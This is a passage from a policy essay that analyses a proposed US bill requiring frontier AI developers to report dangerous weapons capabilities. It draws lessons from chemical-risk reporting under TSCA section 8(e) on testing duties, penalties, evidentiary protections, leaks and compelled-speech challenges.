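The most direct remedy is to require testing as well as reporting. Polinsky and Shavell agree that mandatory disclosure would be the right rule if the government could regulate testing perfectly, but they doubt regulators know enough to do so. Existing testing rules can be narrow. For example, US bicycle makers must test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. A rule that required only written biology questions could similarly miss a model's ability to help people in the laboratory.

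A developer could also comply by running a weak test. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) treats test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, so a careless test that finds nothing proves little. The duty therefore has to cover how hard testers try as well as whether they run a test.

A duty to test also has to apply automatically. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the main US law on industrial chemicals, doesn't require routine testing. According to GAO's *Toxic Substances Control Act* (1994), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to issue a rule to make companies test an existing chemical. Issuing the rule could take 24 to 30 months and cost the agency up to $234,000. A developer might replace an AI model two or three times in that period.

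California's law and the EU's Code of Practice already make large developers assess weapons risks, so those companies can't simply skip the assessments. But a federal law that overrode the state duties and required only reports would bring back the incentive not to test.

### When ignorance is no excuse

A lower standard of evidence stops a company from waiting for proof before it reports. Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) requires a company to report information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a chemical presents a substantial risk. Such information usually comes before proof, according to EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991).

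The EPA found that some companies were discounting alarming results after weighing them against other evidence. It told them to consider reporting certain findings immediately, such as a significant increase in tumors in an animal study, without evaluating them further. An AI regulation could similarly list results that a developer must report before disputing them.

Moran's "reasonably believes" standard would also cover a developer with strong but incomplete evidence, though it would do much less to cover one with no evidence. US courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but the test is strict. In Global-Tech v. SEB, a 2011 patent case, the Supreme Court required both a belief that a fact was highly probable and deliberate action to avoid confirming it. A developer that never thought seriously about weapons might not meet that test.

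Product liability law is stricter because courts assume that a seller knows whatever reasonable testing would have revealed, as *Deciphering the Chemical Soup* (2010) explains. But people can enforce this duty to test only after an untested product has injured them. A reporting law could use the same standard and let the regulator act before any harm. It would need to define reasonable testing, perhaps based on what other leading developers do.

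### Evaluators and employees

Outside evaluators can learn things that a company would rather not know, and a law can require them to report directly to the government. But a company that fears what they might find can give them a narrow assignment, so the law has to set the scope of their work as well as require the company to appoint them.

Moran's bill has no whistleblower protection. Employees can't reveal a capability that no one has tested for, so protection should cover those who report that managers canceled or weakened a test, as well as those who reveal a hidden result. California protects certain employees who disclose a specific and substantial danger, but someone who knew only about a canceled test might not qualify.

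### Penalties

Large fines for failing to report don't make a company test. They may even discourage testing, because a company risks a fine for misjudging a result only if it has one.

Suppose a test costs $2 million and has a 30 percent chance of finding something reportable. A report would cost the company $20 million in delays and extra work. Testing and reporting any such finding would cost $8 million on average, so a company with no duty to test would save that much by not testing.

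If the law required the test and inspectors noticed 90 percent of skipped tests, a fine of about $9 million would cancel that saving. Hiding a bad result saves $20 million and is harder to detect. If officials discovered only 20 percent of hidden results, the fine would have to exceed $100 million. Moran's bill allows fines of up to $2 million a day, so the maximum would reach $100 million after 50 days. That could deter concealment, but the bill has no penalty for skipping the test, which a much smaller fine could deter.

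### Limits on using a report against the company

A developer has less reason to avoid testing if its report can't be used as evidence against it. Under Moran's bill, nobody could use a report, or material created solely to prepare it, against the developer in a civil, criminal or administrative proceeding. People suing the developer couldn't demand to see the report. Federal, state and local governments couldn't use information from it to regulate the developer or take enforcement action.

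There are three exceptions:

- Agencies could use the information to respond to, reduce or prevent a risk to national security or public safety.
- Officials could use it to enforce the reporting law itself.
- Anyone could still be liable for the underlying conduct if the evidence came from an independent source.

The first exception is broad. An order to delay a dangerous model would both regulate the developer and prevent a risk, and the bill's wording favors the government because none of the restrictions may limit preventive use. The bill therefore protects developers mainly from punishment, and a developer couldn't assume that its report wouldn't affect its release date.

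The main objection is that these limits protect negligent developers. Suppose a developer reports that its model can help make a weapon, releases it with filters it knows are poor, and someone then uses the model in an attack. The report might be the clearest evidence of what the developer knew, but the victims couldn't use it.

Supporters can reply that without protection, the company might never have run the test or written down what it found. The victims could still seek the original test records, emails and testimony, because the company didn't create them solely for the report.

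This reply works better for private lawsuits than for government enforcement, because the limit on governments covers information as well as documents. If a state regulator first learned of a failure from a report, the company could argue that everything the regulator found afterwards depended on that report. The bill doesn't define independent evidence. The limits would be worth having if Congress let regulators use any record that the company would have made anyway, required companies to keep their test records, and denied protection to knowingly false reports.

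### What chemical companies did

The longest record of a similar duty comes from section 8(e) of the chemicals law. The EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances* traces the section to concern that manufacturers had been slow to disclose signs of danger, such as evidence that vinyl chloride caused a rare liver cancer in workers.

The duty took effect in 1977, but later enforcement cases showed that some companies weren't complying. Companies complained that the high penalties discouraged audits of old studies. In February 1991, EPA offered fixed penalties to companies that searched their files: $15,000 for each study of effects in humans and $6,000 for any other reportable study, with a maximum of $1 million per company. Under the cap, a company with 300 unreported animal studies would pay $1 million rather than $1.8 million.

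Under the original terms, every submission counted as a violation of the law. EPA then changed the terms so that companies neither admitted nor denied a violation, which removed one reason not to take part.

The programme drew 123 companies. EPA's *Notification of Substantial Risk of Injury to Health and the Environment* reports that about 10,500 submissions followed, although a submission isn't necessarily a single study. They made up about 65 percent of the 16,063 initial submissions the agency received from January 1977 to June 2005.

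This is strong evidence that companies had withheld a great deal of information that they were legally required to report. It also suggests that predictable, limited penalties can get companies to disclose such information. But EPA had warned that it would actively pursue violations by companies that did not take part, so the cap may not be the only reason companies reported. Some submissions may also have had little value, because a company that had reached the cap could send doubtful studies at no extra penalty.

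The programme does not show whether the duty discouraged new research, because the companies had already done these studies. The wider record on testing is poor. *Deciphering the Chemical Soup* cites a 1998 EPA study of about 3,000 chemicals that companies made or imported in very large amounts. Only 7 percent had a full set of basic toxicity data publicly available, and nearly half had no such data available.

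A company gained little from testing because it could never prove a chemical completely safe, while a bad result could bring unwelcome publicity and demands for more tests. Section 8(e) may have discouraged testing further, but tests were also expensive and often optional. Without a comparable industry that had no duty to report, we can't separate these causes.

EPA still received an average of 390 initial submissions a year in fiscal years 2006 to 2008, and partly credited publicity about enforcement for a recent increase. Companies also told the agency that the findings had led them to warn workers, change labels or stop production. A reporting duty can therefore be useful even if it discourages some tests, but the chemical record gives little support for leaving testing optional.

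### Whom the duty would miss

**Foreign developers** are the hardest to reach. Moran's bill covers any person or entity that develops a designated model, and it would let the Commerce Department investigate abroad where other laws allow. A Chinese company that sells services in the United States risks that business if it ignores a US fine, but one with no American business has little reason to comply. US officials could download and test an open model from DeepSeek or Alibaba themselves, but not a foreign model whose developer kept it private.

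**Companies that modify open models** would fall under Moran's bill only if the Secretary of Commerce determined that their changes had brought the model up to a coverage threshold. A small company might not know it was covered until the government told it, and the government might not know the modified model existed.

The original developer can reduce this gap by testing what others could turn its model into. Before releasing its open gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology and concluded that this version didn't reach the company's High level. A law could require such a test before a developer publishes a capable model's parameters, or weights. The test still wouldn't account for later improvements in training methods.

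**Developers below the size limits** are exempt from most of the state duties, which apply only above $500 million in revenue. Developers of specialized biological models may also be exempt because they use too little computing power. Moran's bill sets no revenue limit, so Commerce could cover a small company with a dangerous model. But covering small companies might not produce many reports. Section 8(e) doesn't exempt them, yet EPA says nearly all reports come from large and medium-sized companies, mainly because only larger companies can afford toxicity tests. Free government testing would help a ten-person start-up more than a duty it couldn't afford to carry out.

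### When the weights are already public

Even after people have downloaded a model, a report can help the defenders whom O'Brien and colleagues want to alert, though it can't undo the downloads. If a model was especially good at helping users avoid suspicion when ordering materials, for example, suppliers could look for the behavior it recommends. Websites that host models could remove the main copies, which would slow casual users but not determined ones. Other developers could check their next open models for the same ability before publishing them.

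The report is much more useful before the developer publishes the model's weights, when it can still keep them private. For open models, a law should therefore require developers to submit the test result and the report some weeks before they release the weights, whatever the usual deadline.

### Cost, leaks and compelled speech

Critics of a reporting duty worry about its cost. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) notes that Commerce would consult developers on the thresholds, partly to avoid unnecessary burdens. The paperwork itself should be affordable. The EPA estimated that an initial chemical-risk report takes 51 hours, most of them spent reviewing the data and deciding whether to report. If an AI report took ten times as long and staff cost $200 an hour, the company would spend about $100,000.

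Testing costs far more than reporting. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, though a law that started with cheap tests would need few such trials. Cost is also a weaker objection for leading developers, because they already test their models for weapons risks.

Leaks are a more serious concern. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) warns that the techniques testers use to draw out a dangerous capability could help someone do the same with a similar model. Competitors who saw the results might also realize they were falling behind and cut back on safety to catch up.

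Moran's bill would exempt reports from public-records laws and require Commerce to set up procedures to protect them. But Commerce could share them with other agencies and would have to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs. Hackers could also get into the reports despite these protections. In January 2024, intruders broke into a US government system that held chemical plants' security assessments. The agency that ran the system found no evidence that they had taken data but couldn't rule out that they had seen some.

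The government could reduce the damage from a leak by collecting less. A first notice could name the model, the weapon type and the size of the uplift, which is enough to decide whether to investigate. Officials could then examine the prompts and sample answers at the company or in a secure facility. Congress could learn of a report without receiving the testers' methods.

A company might also object that a duty to report is compelled speech, which the First Amendment restricts. In August 2024, in NetChoice v. Bonta, a federal appeals court found that part of a California law was probably unconstitutional because it required online businesses to assess whether their services could expose children to harmful content. The state argued that the assessments were confidential, but the court held that the First Amendment still applied. A month later, in X Corp. v. Bonta, the same court found that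 California's requirement for social media companies to report how they defined and handled content such as hate speech was also probably unconstitutional.

Those laws made companies give opinions about controversial but often lawful speech, whereas a duty to report weapons tests would make them disclose measurements. In a 2018 case about clinics for pregnant women, the Supreme Court said it was not questioning the legality of long-accepted health and safety warnings, or of purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products. Even if a court applied the strictest standard of review, preventing mass-casualty attacks would be a compelling reason for the duty, but the government would still have to show that it had drawn the duty narrowly.

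None of these cases involved testing whether AI models can help develop weapons, so the outcome is uncertain. Moran's bill may be most vulnerable where it requires developers to describe suspected implications for national security, because that takes judgment. A duty to report the score, the test conditions and the comparison group would be easier to defend, and officials could judge the implications themselves.
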